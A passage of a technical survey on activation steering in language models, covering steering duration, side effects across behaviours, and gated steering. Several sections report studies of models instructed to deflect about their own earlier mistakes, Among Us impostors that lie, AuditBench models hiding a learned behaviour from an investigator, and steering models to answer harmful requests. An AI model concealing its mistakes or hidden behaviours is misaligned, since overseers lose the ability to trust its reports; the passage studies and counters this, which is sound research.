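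The method worked less well for instructions about format. With the all-layer vectors of varying strength, four models followed these instructions 59% of the time on average, compared with 72% with prompts. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer. Some of these instructions include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, and a single direction can't represent both two and three. Without those instructions, a version trained on output probabilities beat prompting in three of the four models.

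Hints that name an answer also differ in a detail, the answer itself. A vector built from many such hints could at most make the model more likely to accept whichever answer the prompt suggests, and if a question came with no hint, there would be no suggested answer to accept.

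## How long the direction is added

A vector that reproduces a hint's effect at one token tends not to reproduce it at later tokens, but researchers often keep adding the same vector until the answer ends. Adding the vector just once can also have a lasting effect, because the model stores the changed activation and may write a different word as a result. Persistent steering changes the activation directly at every token, and each change can have the same lasting effects.

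### How edits build up

Suppose a researcher steers a 40-layer model after layer 20. Later tokens can access the stored edit only in layers 21 to 40. The edit can affect layers 1 to 20 only by changing which words the model writes, because each word is fed back in at the first layer.

Attention limits how far the stored edits can build up over time. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so a token receives a weighted average of the edits to earlier tokens rather than their sum. But as the answer gets longer relative to the prompt, more of the attention falls on edited tokens, and the layers can compound the effect.

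As a rough example, suppose each of the 20 later layers shifts every token by a further 5% of the average shift in the tokens so far. If the researcher adds a vector of length 1 at every token, the shift grows by 5% per layer and ends at 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. If the researcher steers only one token in twenty, the average shift grows from 0.05 to about 0.13, and the unsteered tokens end up with a shift of about 0.08. Real layers are less regular, and some would weaken the shift instead of passing it on.

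Steering's effect through the generated words has no such limit. One changed word can change all the words after it, even once steering has stopped, and each further addition of the direction acts on text that earlier additions have already changed.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that the effects of activation steering can amplify across layers and over time, making it unstable and sensitive to the exact settings. Their method avoids this by editing the key-value cache once and making no further edits at later tokens. Vitenko cites a study in which edits at every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

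### One token, five tokens or the whole answer

Zhu and Zhu compared steering at one token, at five tokens and throughout the answer in four models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. They used one measure of control and one of capability for each of five tasks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

| Task | Steering succeeds if the response | Capability test |
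|---|---|---|
| Safety | gives no real help with a harmful request | MMLU-Pro |
| Sentiment | is clearly positive | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | is respectful and courteous | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | ends with the answer in a box | MATH-500 |
| Plain answer | ends with the answer in plain text | MATH-500 |

For the first three tasks, the directions came from 100 sentences with the property and 100 without it. For the two formats, Zhu and Zhu subtracted the average activation on 50 maths problems without the format instruction from the average with it. These two directions are the closest to hint directions, since they come from the same questions with and without extra text. But the format instruction concerns only how to write the answer, not how to find it.

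They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation. On 50 tuning examples, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. This allows quite a large loss, since a model that scores 60% without steering could fall to 48%. They also tested COAST, a method that rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the direction without changing the activation's length.

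Across the models and tasks, steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the control of persistent steering and preserved more capability. Five tokens generally gave more control than one but reduced capability somewhat. Persistent steering, which covers the whole answer, gave the most control in some cases. For safety in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it gave modestly more control than steering a short prefix and reduced capability more. Making persistent steering stronger in that case improved safety only a little and reduced capability a lot.

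The comparison may understate how well persistent steering works. Each strength tested is ten times the one before, so if 0.1 is too weak for a whole answer and 1 is too strong, a value such as 0.3 might have worked better than either.

Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so a prompt for a plain answer has to overcome that tendency. In such cases, adding the direction briefly may be more useful than giving an instruction.

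They also tried reducing the strength gradually in the smaller OLMo model. One schedule reduced it in a straight line to zero. Another used

strength at token t = starting strength × exp(−t / 128)

which leaves 37% of the strength after 128 tokens and 2% after 512.

Two other methods adapt the strength to the text. Dynamic activation composition sets it to the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the vector, up to a limit of 2, so the vector is added only weakly where it would barely change the prediction. Adaptive activation steering uses a probe to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the activation already has the desired property, and sets the strength to 12 × (1 − score). A score of 0.9, for example, gives a strength of 1.2.

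Some of these methods gave more control than a short prefix in several tasks, but none consistently improved both control and capability. A fixed cutoff is also much simpler, and dynamic activation composition needs extra runs of the model at every token.

### What the capability scores leave out

The results suggest that short steering does less damage than persistent steering. However, the capability scores are averages, so they show only the net change, not which questions got worse answers. Correcting wrong answers was also not the aim in any of the five tasks.

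They also do not show how brief steering affects later text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the effect could persist through a lasting change in the model's internal state or through the words the model wrote because of the steering. For refusals, the words could be enough. In their example, the model began with "Sorry" after one steered token and went on to refuse. Similarly, adding the word "To" to a maths prompt gave most of the benefit of a vector trained for the last layer.

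The words in the model's reasoning are a less obvious explanation for the answer formats, because the format appears only after the reasoning. A researcher could test this explanation by copying the steered model's reasoning into an unsteered run. If the model still chose the steered format, the words must have caused it, but if it went back to its usual format, the stored states must have mattered.

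### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

Zhu and Zhu used ordinary directions and stopped adding them early. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors to be added at only a few prompt tokens. Such a vector works only through the stored keys and values and the words that follow, so training can favour directions whose effects last.

They also trained the strength together with the direction. Researchers usually choose the strength afterwards by trial, which can mean sampling hundreds of steered responses for each vector. If α is the strength and v the direction, the model's activation changes by αv, and one training step alters this product by

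Δα × v + α × Δv + Δα × Δv

The first term comes from changing only the strength, the second from changing only the direction, and the third from changing both. If one term is much larger than the others, training mostly adjusts either the strength or the direction. If the terms grow with the size of the model, training becomes unstable.

For activations of n numbers, Bao and colleagues' solution is to start α at around √n and the numbers in v at around 1/√n, and to scale the two learning rates in the same way. With 4,096 numbers, √n is 64, so each product is around 64 × 1/64 = 1, whichever term it comes from. These are only scales, so researchers still have to find the constants by search, but only once for each layer of a model rather than once for each vector.

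The main test was AxBench, where a model has to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its response while still following the user's instruction. Bao and colleagues report that their vectors, which are added only to the prompt, beat traditional vectors added to both the prompt and the response. The prompt-only vectors also better balanced general ability with resistance to attempts to suppress the concept.

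This goes further than the prefix experiments because a bridge can come up anywhere in a response, not just in its opening words. In Qwen2.5-32B, the effect could last through contexts of about 1,000 tokens, but maths solutions are often much longer. In Vitenko's experiments, the unsteered model's responses to MATH-500 averaged 5,602 tokens.

The Activation Steering for Hinting method, which trains a vector to replace partial solutions, adds its vector at every token. Training a prompt-only version on the same responses would show whether the benefit depends on adding the vector after the prompt. Switching off the existing vector after the prompt would be a weaker test, because that vector was trained to be added at every token.

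### Thirty-six pushes in one answer

Vitenko's direction discourages a model from re-checking its work. He adds it many times in one answer, which makes it a useful test of whether the effects of steering build up. In a stability check on 120 maths questions, he used an earlier version built from 297 reasoning traces and added it at every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer. Each added vector had the same norm as the activation.

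The table gives the share of paragraphs that opened with a sign of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Hmm".

| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th paragraph | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

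The effect did not fade, and the random vector, which Vitenko added at the same places and with the same magnitude, had little effect. Paragraphs stayed about the same length and the steered text became less repetitive as it went on, so there was no sign of a gradual breakdown. However, the later rows include only answers long enough to reach them, so any answers that steering cut short would be missing from the rows where damage should be easiest to see.

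Vitenko also measured the effect of the stored edits directly. He ran each of 789 steered answers to hard questions through the model twice, once with the vector and once without it, and compared the probability of every token in the two runs. For tokens immediately after a steered break, the vector typically made the written token 793 times as likely. For all other tokens, the typical ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

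The stored edits therefore had very little effect on most later tokens. One reason may be that paragraph breaks make up only 3% to 5% of the text, so most of what a token attends to is unedited. These answers averaged about 2,450 tokens, so roughly 22 tokens per answer fell outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. A change to one of those could still matter if the token was a number or a sign. The test also holds the words fixed, so it doesn't measure any effects of the steered model writing different words.

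A weaker push at a single break made doubt somewhat less common. At breaks where the unsteered model had originally written "Wait", 96.5% of new unsteered continuations opened the next paragraph with doubt. Adding a vector built for that break, a quarter as long as the activation, lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector lowered it only to 94.1%. Vitenko did not follow these continuations beyond 60 tokens. But if stored edits have as little effect as the replay suggests, one push would not prevent doubt at the other 35 breaks, and he would have to repeat it.

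### A steady effect can still cause regressions

A vector that works throughout an answer can also do harm throughout it. On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, Vitenko's final version used 45.8% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points (95% interval 0.21 to 1.42). On MATH-500, the accuracy loss grew with difficulty, from zero at level 1 to 0.8 points at level 2, 1.0 at level 3, 2.0 at level 4 and 8.2 at level 5.

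The losses were also large on 128 competition problems, and bigger models did not reliably avoid them.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy without steering | Change with steering, in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30B-A3B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235B-A22B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

The most likely explanation is that harder problems need more of the checks that the vector removes, but Vitenko's tests can't distinguish this from other side effects. On the competition problems, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses. At a strength of 2, above the 1.5 in the table, the largest model reached its token limit in 39% of its responses. Halving the strength in the smallest model reduced the loss only from 7.0 points to 5.6.

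Changing when the vector was first added made little difference in a small test with 200 questions. Vitenko began adding it at the first paragraph break or after 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Token use fell by between 44% and 52% each time, and the accuracy changes followed no clear pattern.

In another experiment, he waited until the model had given the same answer when asked at four successive breaks, typically after about 540 tokens of reasoning. If the model then reasoned on as usual, it reached 53.2% accuracy after another 2,388 tokens. With the vector, it reached 53.0% after another 588 tokens, although the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.7. Returning the repeated answer immediately gave only 39.5%. The later reasoning was evidently useful, but the model could do it in far fewer tokens on these mostly school-level problems.

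### Recovery while the vector is still on

Models sometimes return to the question while they are still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards concepts unrelated to the prompt. They took most of their directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many directions, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They added one direction at every generated token and set its strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

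In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75, but it included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in the 7,892 responses without steering. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without comment. They tested five models from two families, so they can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

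Restarts were most common when the steering strength was just below the calibrated value. Weaker steering caused too little drift for the model to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses into an unsteered run of the same model. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matching steered runs. The off-topic words are enough to cause a restart, so the model does not need to detect the vector. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better attempt, compared with about half of the steered ones.

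This is a reason to stop steering early. If brief steering leads to a wrong answer, the model can attempt to correct it without further interference. Persistent steering makes the model less likely to attempt a correction, and makes any attempt less likely to succeed.

The off-topic words don't fully explain how the model stays on the subject after it restarts. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared the text after the restart with two other steered continuations. Continuations from scratch averaged 8.7 for relevance, those that followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered response averaged 30.4, and the model's own text after the restart averaged 54.5. Relevant context clearly helps, but the model's own correction seems to help more than an on-topic passage of the same length. Some of this advantage probably comes from selection, because the researchers counted only improved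 second attempts as recoveries and did not select the other continuations for success.

Some evidence also suggests that particular internal features contribute to recoveries. The researchers found 26 autoencoder features that responded differently when prompts were paired with the wrong responses. Setting these features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% after removing random features with similar activity. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features reduced recoveries by 30% to 45%. Most recoveries still occurred, however, and the researchers consider the features too varied to call a monitoring circuit.

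Even while the vector was on, telling the model to stop and return to the subject after going off-topic raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, so a prompt can work against steering.

All of these directions were irrelevant to the question, which made the mistakes easy to notice. A vector built from hints would be more likely to cause a plausible step towards a wrong answer. The model might then restart less often, because nothing in the text would look out of place.

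### When a short span is enough

Steering for a short span seems to be enough when an early choice determines the rest of the response, as with a refusal. It can also work for a final format or a recurring concept, although the evidence doesn't show how the effect persists in those cases. Since longer steering tends to reduce capability more, it makes sense to try one token first and extend the span only if control is too weak.

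Continued steering seems more useful when the same choice recurs and each push has only a local effect. Re-checking is the clearest example, because the model can start a new check at every paragraph break. Vitenko steered only at those breaks, which left at least 95% of the tokens without direct steering. So even when steering must be repeated, it need not be applied at every token.

Neither case quite fits a vector meant to make answers correct, because the many choices in a solution call for different changes. In the ChainSearch puzzle, steering more often mainly added regressions. If a hint vector works by improving the start of the solution, adding it for only one or five tokens should still correct most of the same failures and cause fewer regressions. If most of those corrections disappear with the shorter span, adding the vector at later tokens is also useful.

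## Losses on other tasks, and steering only where it is needed

Persistent steering affects every request a model handles while the vector is on, including requests unrelated to the vector's purpose. A vector that improves maths answers could also make the model flatter its users, and a maths test would not reveal this. Researchers can look for such losses by testing many behaviours. They can also try to reduce them with gated steering, which adds the vector only where a measured signal indicates that steering is needed.

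### Side effects across seven kinds of behaviour

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 17 datasets. Three of their five steering methods add a direction and two remove one. They aimed to make the models answer harmful requests, invent fewer claims or show less social bias. The directions came from contrasting examples of these behaviours, not from hints.

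| Kind of behaviour | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Share of harmful requests that the model answers |
| Hallucination | Share of answers without invented or contradictory claims |
| Bias | Accuracy on questions that invite stereotypes or agreement with toxic statements |
| Social behaviours | Share of responses free of a fault: sycophancy, favouring a brand, claiming human traits or prolonging the conversation |
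| Reasoning | Accuracy on science and expert-level questions |
| Epistemic integrity | Share of answers that avoid common misconceptions, and of rewritten opinions that keep their original stance |
| Normative judgement | Share of moral choices in dilemmas, and share of left-leaning choices on political questions |

In the worst case, a score for a social behaviour fell by 76%. That is the most extreme of hundreds of results, so it says little about the usual loss. For a broader measure, Siu and colleagues calculated what they call entanglement:

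entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the target behaviour. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, their average change is 0 but the entanglement is 10. Within one dataset, the answers that steering corrects can still cancel out the ones it makes wrong.

Entanglement was highest for social behaviours and normative judgement. The highest value for any kind of behaviour was above 10% in the Llama model and around 5% in the other two. Entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning, but this is a weak test of persistent steering because errors could not build up over a long solution. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single token and wrote at most 64 tokens on the other tests.

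The side effects were also hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering the models to answer harmful requests severely worsened Llama's scores for explicit bias and morality but hardly affected Qwen's. A researcher who found a vector safe in one model would therefore have to retest it in another.

The damage depends partly on how researchers choose the steering strength. For the methods that add a direction, Siu and colleagues tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, then kept the layer and strength that worked best on the target behaviour. Without the KL check, steering was at least as effective for harmfulness and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

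### Coherence at strengths from 1 to 20

Bas and Novak (2025) report a much larger loss in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. Each vector was the difference in means between responses to prompts for and against the behaviour. The prompts described a character or style, so the vectors were not hint directions in the sense of help with an answer.

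GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 on coherence (fluency and internal consistency) and relevance (whether the response stayed on the question). Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

These averages cover "all trials", and Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength rose and came close to zero at the top of the range. If the averages include the whole range, they combine moderate steering with steering too strong to be useful. A mean of about 49 could come from a coherence of 85 at half the strengths and 14 at the other half, in which case it would reflect the range of strengths tested more than performance at the best setting.

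The target behaviour was most pronounced at low to moderate steering strengths and weakened at higher ones, so a researcher who keeps raising the strength can lose both the intended effect and the model's coherence. For a vegan character, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths, presumably because they contained less noise.

Steering worked much better for some behaviours than others. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For famous people, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a general disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. They steered only one layer, so other layers might do better, but the pattern suggests that steering is a poor replacement for hints whose value lies in a specific fact or step.

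### How much a gate can gain

Suppose a gate flags some questions as likely failures, and the researcher steers only those. Let the hit rate t be the share of wrong answers that the gate flags, and let the false-alarm rate p be the share of right answers that it flags. As before, a is the accuracy without steering, f the share of wrong answers that steering corrects and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

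net gain per question = (1 − a)tf − apb

This assumes that f and b are the same for flagged and unflagged questions. For 1,000 questions with a = 90%, f = 30% and b = 4%, a gate with t = 70% and p = 10% flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every question | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| Steer flagged questions | 21 | About 4 | About +17 |

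The gate gives up nine corrections to avoid about 32 regressions. It also raises the break-even accuracy from 88% to

tf / (tf + pb) = 0.21 / 0.214, or about 98%

At 99% accuracy, even this gate would correct about two answers and spoil about four.

The net gain depends heavily on the assumption about f and b. A gate that relies on the model's uncertainty will tend to flag right answers that only just beat their rivals, and those are the easiest to spoil. If steering spoiled 20% of the flagged right answers instead of 4%, it would spoil 18 and the net gain would shrink to 3. In the worst case, all 36 answers that the vector can spoil would be among the 90 flagged, for a net loss of 15, which is worse than steering every question. But narrowly wrong answers are also easier to correct, so f may be higher among the flagged questions too.

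Siu and colleagues tested a gate that limits steering to certain types of request. The method steers only if the cosine similarity between an activation from the prompt and a chosen vector exceeds a threshold. For harmful requests, gated steering worked as well as ungated steering without the KL check, and it reduced entanglement almost to the level with the check. Gated steering did poorly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions the researchers had used to set the threshold.

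Even with the gate, Llama became more biased, made worse moral choices and answered more harmful requests when the researchers steered it against one form of hallucination. A gate that recognises the type of request is enough only when every request of that type needs the same change. For example, it may not distinguish a maths question the model is about to get right from one it is about to get wrong.

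### A classifier that supplies the direction and the threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a gate at every token. The researchers worked with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. In each of 50 training scenarios, a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, stated that the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in some code. A user then asked about the work, and the prompt ended with an instruction either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect.

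The researchers averaged the activations over each response and trained a linear classifier to separate the honest responses from the dishonest ones. The resulting direction represents honesty about a known mistake, not the effect of a hint on the model's answer. The classifier calculates w · h + c for an activation h, where w is a vector of weights and c is a constant. A positive result means "honest". Dividing w by its length gives the direction, and the boundary lies where an activation's projection onto that direction equals

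m = −c / length of w

The projection, ρ, is the dot product of the activation and the direction. If w is (3, 4) and c is −10, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and m is 2. An activation of (2, 3) has a projection of 3.6, which is above m, so it counts as honest. An activation of (1, 0) has a projection of 0.6, so it doesn't.

The fixed push adds the same vector to every token, as in ordinary steering. The two selective methods change only tokens with a projection below m:

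target method: new projection = average honest projection + strength × its standard deviation

mirror method: new projection = ρ + 2 × strength × (m − ρ)

Suppose the boundary is 2, the fixed push adds 2, the target is 4 and the mirror method has a strength of 1. Three tokens would change like this:

| Original projection | Fixed push | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
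| 1.9 | 3.9 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The selective methods differ mainly in how they treat a token just below the boundary, as the middle row shows. The mirror method barely changes it, while the target method moves it all the way to the target.

A gate that acts at every token has many chances to make a mistake. If it flagged 1% of the tokens in correct answers, independently of one another, it would steer at least once in over 99% of correct answers that are 500 tokens long. Small corrections near the boundary therefore matter more than they would with one decision per question.

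### Honesty restored, and what it cost

The researchers tested the vectors on 112 new scenarios with the dishonest instruction in place. Another language model scored honesty from 0 to 100. The table shows the best settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an honest, unsteered response.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction, no steering | 93 | 94 |
| Dishonest instruction, no steering | 24 | 31 |
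| Dishonest instruction, fixed push | 75 | 80 |
| Dishonest instruction, target method | 77 | 66 |
| Dishonest instruction, mirror method | 62 | 54 |

The selective methods were not generally better at restoring honesty, and the mirror method was the weakest in both models. The best settings were extreme, with a target 36 standard deviations above the average honest projection, although these are standard deviations of whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. The researchers seem to have chosen the settings on the same scenarios used for the reported scores, so the scores may be slightly too high.

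These results depend on steering the prompt as well as the response. When the researchers steered only the generated tokens, as in most of the earlier experiments, they recovered much less honesty. Honesty in Llama reached 38 with the fixed push and 42 with either selective method, and in Qwen it reached 39 to 47. Steering the prompt probably weakens the stored effect of the dishonest instruction before the response begins.

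The advantage of the selective methods was on other tasks. The table shows Llama's accuracy on MMLU with the honesty vector and with a second vector, built the same way to replace dismissive replies with compassionate ones.

| | Honesty vector | Compassion vector |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Fixed push | About 69% | About 75% |
| Target method | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror method | 78.9% | 82.1% |

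These figures imply that, with the honesty vector, at least 20% of the answers that were right without steering became wrong under the target method, and at least 4% under the mirror method. The true shares could be higher, because any wrong answers that steering corrected would have partly offset the losses.

The target method did so badly because the boundary was in the wrong place for exam questions. The classifier had learned to separate honest accounts of a mistake from dishonest ones, but exam answers aren't accounts of a mistake. In Llama, many neutral tokens had projections near or below the boundary, so the target method gave them a large, unnecessary push. In Qwen, the same method changed MMLU accuracy by only about 0.6 points with the honesty vector, and the mirror method stayed within about 2.5 points.

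A third vector, against abusive replies, gave a clearer result. With the fixed push at a strength of 3, Llama's score for avoiding abuse rose from 19.6 to 85.0. When a judge compared ordinary responses at that strength, it preferred the steered model's to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time, although this test used a slightly later layer. The two selective methods scored 83.1 and 79.0 for avoiding abuse, and the judge preferred their responses 44% to 53% of the time at every strength tested.

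### Repetition over a conversation

Steering can also do damage that appears only after several exchanges. The researchers ran 20 conversations of five turns about concealed mistakes and 40 conversations of ten turns with a distressed user. They measured how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had already appeared. Both measures rise in any long conversation, so they compared steered conversations with unsteered ones.

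In Llama, all three methods kept the intended trait throughout. The fixed push caused the most repetition, followed by the target method and then the mirror method. In the honesty conversations, the mirror method's repetition stayed close to that of the honest, unsteered model. With the fixed push for compassion, coherence also declined over the ten turns. Repeated four-word sequences within a single response rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine.

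The researchers also found that both traits were more stable across turns in Qwen with steering than without it. They drew no separate conclusion about repetition in Qwen, so the ranking of the three methods is based mainly on the Llama results.

### One honesty direction in four other settings

The same honesty direction worked on several tests quite unlike its training scenarios. On MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. The fixed push reached 77.1%, so the gate was not responsible for the transfer. Qwen's share rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

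The researchers also had language models play *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors lie to the other players. When they steered only the impostors in Llama, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The win rate also rose with Qwen. The researchers attribute the change to honesty because they say these methods caused no measurable loss of ability. But the target method had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the 95% may reflect impostors who played worse, and the mirror method's 80% is better evidence that honesty caused the change.

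In AuditBench, one model has learned a hidden behaviour that it does not disclose, and a second model, the investigator, tries to find it. With the selective honesty methods as a tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty vector. The selective methods differ from the benchmark's vector in both the direction and how it is applied, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

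The fourth test used a Llama model after further training on risky financial advice, which had made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Its score on MASK, which measures honesty, had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. The share of misaligned responses fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method, compared with zero in the original model.

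*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* takes this as evidence that the extra training did not rotate the honesty direction. The result does not rule out a moderate rotation, though, because a direction can keep working after one. The four tests do show that one direction can work far beyond the prompts that produced it, at least for a trait such as honesty, where the desired change is the same each time.

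### Fixing the score instead of the push

The target method gives every flagged token the same projection. Other methods instead choose a cosine similarity between the activation and the direction, and change each token by whatever amount is needed to reach it. Let ρ be a token's projection onto the direction, r the length of the rest of its activation and γ the chosen score. The amount to add along the direction is

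shift = r × γ / √(1 − γ²) − ρ

Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the chosen score is 0.6. An activation of (0, 4) needs a shift of 3, while (3, 4) already has a score of 0.6 and needs none.

| Method | From (0, 4) | From (3, 4) | From (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to every token | (3, 4) | (6, 4) | (9, 4) |
| Set the score to 0.6 by adding | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Set the score to 0.6 by rotating | (2.4, 3.2) | (3, 4) | (4.33, 5.77) |

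Steering to a fixed score avoids pushing tokens that already have enough of the property. But without a gate, it also lowers tokens that score above the chosen value, as the last column shows. If the aim is more honesty, there is no reason to lower the tokens that already score highest for honesty. The target method avoids this by changing only tokens below the boundary.

Rotation, as in the COAST method that Zhu and Zhu tested, keeps the activation's length. Adding changes the length, and by a lot at high scores. Reaching a score of 0.96 from (0, 4) by adding gives (13.7, 4), which has a length of 14.3. Rotation gives (3.84, 1.12), which points the same way but still has a length of 4.

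Most transformers rescale an activation before attention or the MLP uses it, so the next step would receive nearly the same input from both. The two diverge when the model adds that step's output to the stream. An output of length 2 can turn an activation of length 4 a long way but hardly turns one of length 14.3. Rotation therefore makes the edit easier for later layers to overwrite, and it also leaves the activation more exposed to any errors the edit causes in those layers. Separate settings for angle and length would let a researcher control these effects independently.

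Setting the score to a fixed value solves the problem of uneven pushes, but it doesn't identify wrong answers, because an activation can have a low score for a property whether or not the model is about to answer correctly.

### A gate for answers under pushback

Lee tested a gate designed to identify wrong answers. Without a gate, all the directions for keeping an answer under pushback had moved Qwen3-4B along the same tradeoff curve, so the model caved less but also corrected itself less. Lee then added the direction only when the gate predicted that the model's first answer was right. In some versions, Lee also subtracted the direction when the gate predicted a wrong answer, to encourage the model to change it.

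The best gates raised accuracy by 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 point in Qwen3-8B. Lee compared these with an oracle gate, which requires knowing whether each first answer is right and so could not exist in practice. It raised accuracy by 6.9 and 1.5 points. In the smaller model, a perfect gate would move off the curve by protecting right answers while still letting the model correct wrong ones. The real gates hardly improved on ungated steering, and a gain of 0.4 points is too small to show that they moved off the curve.

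In the larger model, the real gate achieved two thirds of the oracle's gain. Even the oracle's gain was small, because the direction was weak and a gate only controls where the vector is applied.

The gates predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. If a gate's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of right answers would catch about 48% of wrong ones. Under the same assumption, the gate in the earlier example, which caught 70%, would need an AUROC of about 0.90.

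Even so, this gate should have done better. If it flagged 30% of right answers, it would catch about 76% of wrong ones. At the caving and correction rates from the ungated experiment, the model would abandon about 40 right answers per 1,000 questions under pushback. Steering the unflagged answers would save 70% of those 40, or 28, but block about 10 corrections. The net gain would be 1.8 points, several times the 0.4 that Lee measured.

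The likely explanation is that this estimate assumes the model caves equally often on flagged and unflagged answers. Lee found that the model's confidence in a right answer predicted whether the model would later abandon that answer, with an AUROC of 0.747 when replies were short. The right answers that most need protection are therefore often the uncertain ones, which a gate is most likely to mistake for wrong answers, so the assumption of equal rates fails in practice.

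### What a shared direction can't supply

A researcher could train a classifier on activations with and without hints, just as the honesty researchers did with honest and dishonest responses. The classifier would supply a direction and a threshold, but the threshold would separate questions with a hint from questions without one. A new question has no hint, so the gate would flag nearly all of them, including those the model would get right. With t and p both close to 1, gated steering would be almost the same as steering every question.

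The gate needs separate evidence that this particular answer is wrong. That evidence could come from low confidence, disagreement between several sampled answers, or a probe trained on right and wrong solutions. However, it can come too late. The ChainSearch probes, for example, became accurate only near the end of a solution, when a vector could no longer improve the earlier steps.

One way to avoid this is to let the model answer without steering, check the answers for signs of error, and repeat only the flagged questions with steering. In the earlier example, this would mean repeating 160 of 1,000 questions. The proper control would be to repeat the same 160 without steering.

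The counts of corrected failures and new regressions also set an upper limit on what any gate could gain, since a perfect gate would keep every correction and avoid every regression. The ChainSearch vector corrected five answers and spoiled four, so a perfect gate would raise its net gain from one problem to five out of 256, or about 2 percentage points. A gate could gain more in the medical experiment, where removing a direction corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177. If the correction and regression rates stayed the same among flagged questions, a gate there would produce a net gain once its false-alarm rate fell below 74% of its hit rate.

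For some tasks, a computer can check whether the model's answer is right. With Lean, a researcher could keep every valid proof from the unsteered model and steer only on the theorems it had failed to prove. This would take extra computing time but could not spoil a proof the model already had. Most questions have no such checker, and steering only when the model's confidence is low will miss its confident wrong answers.
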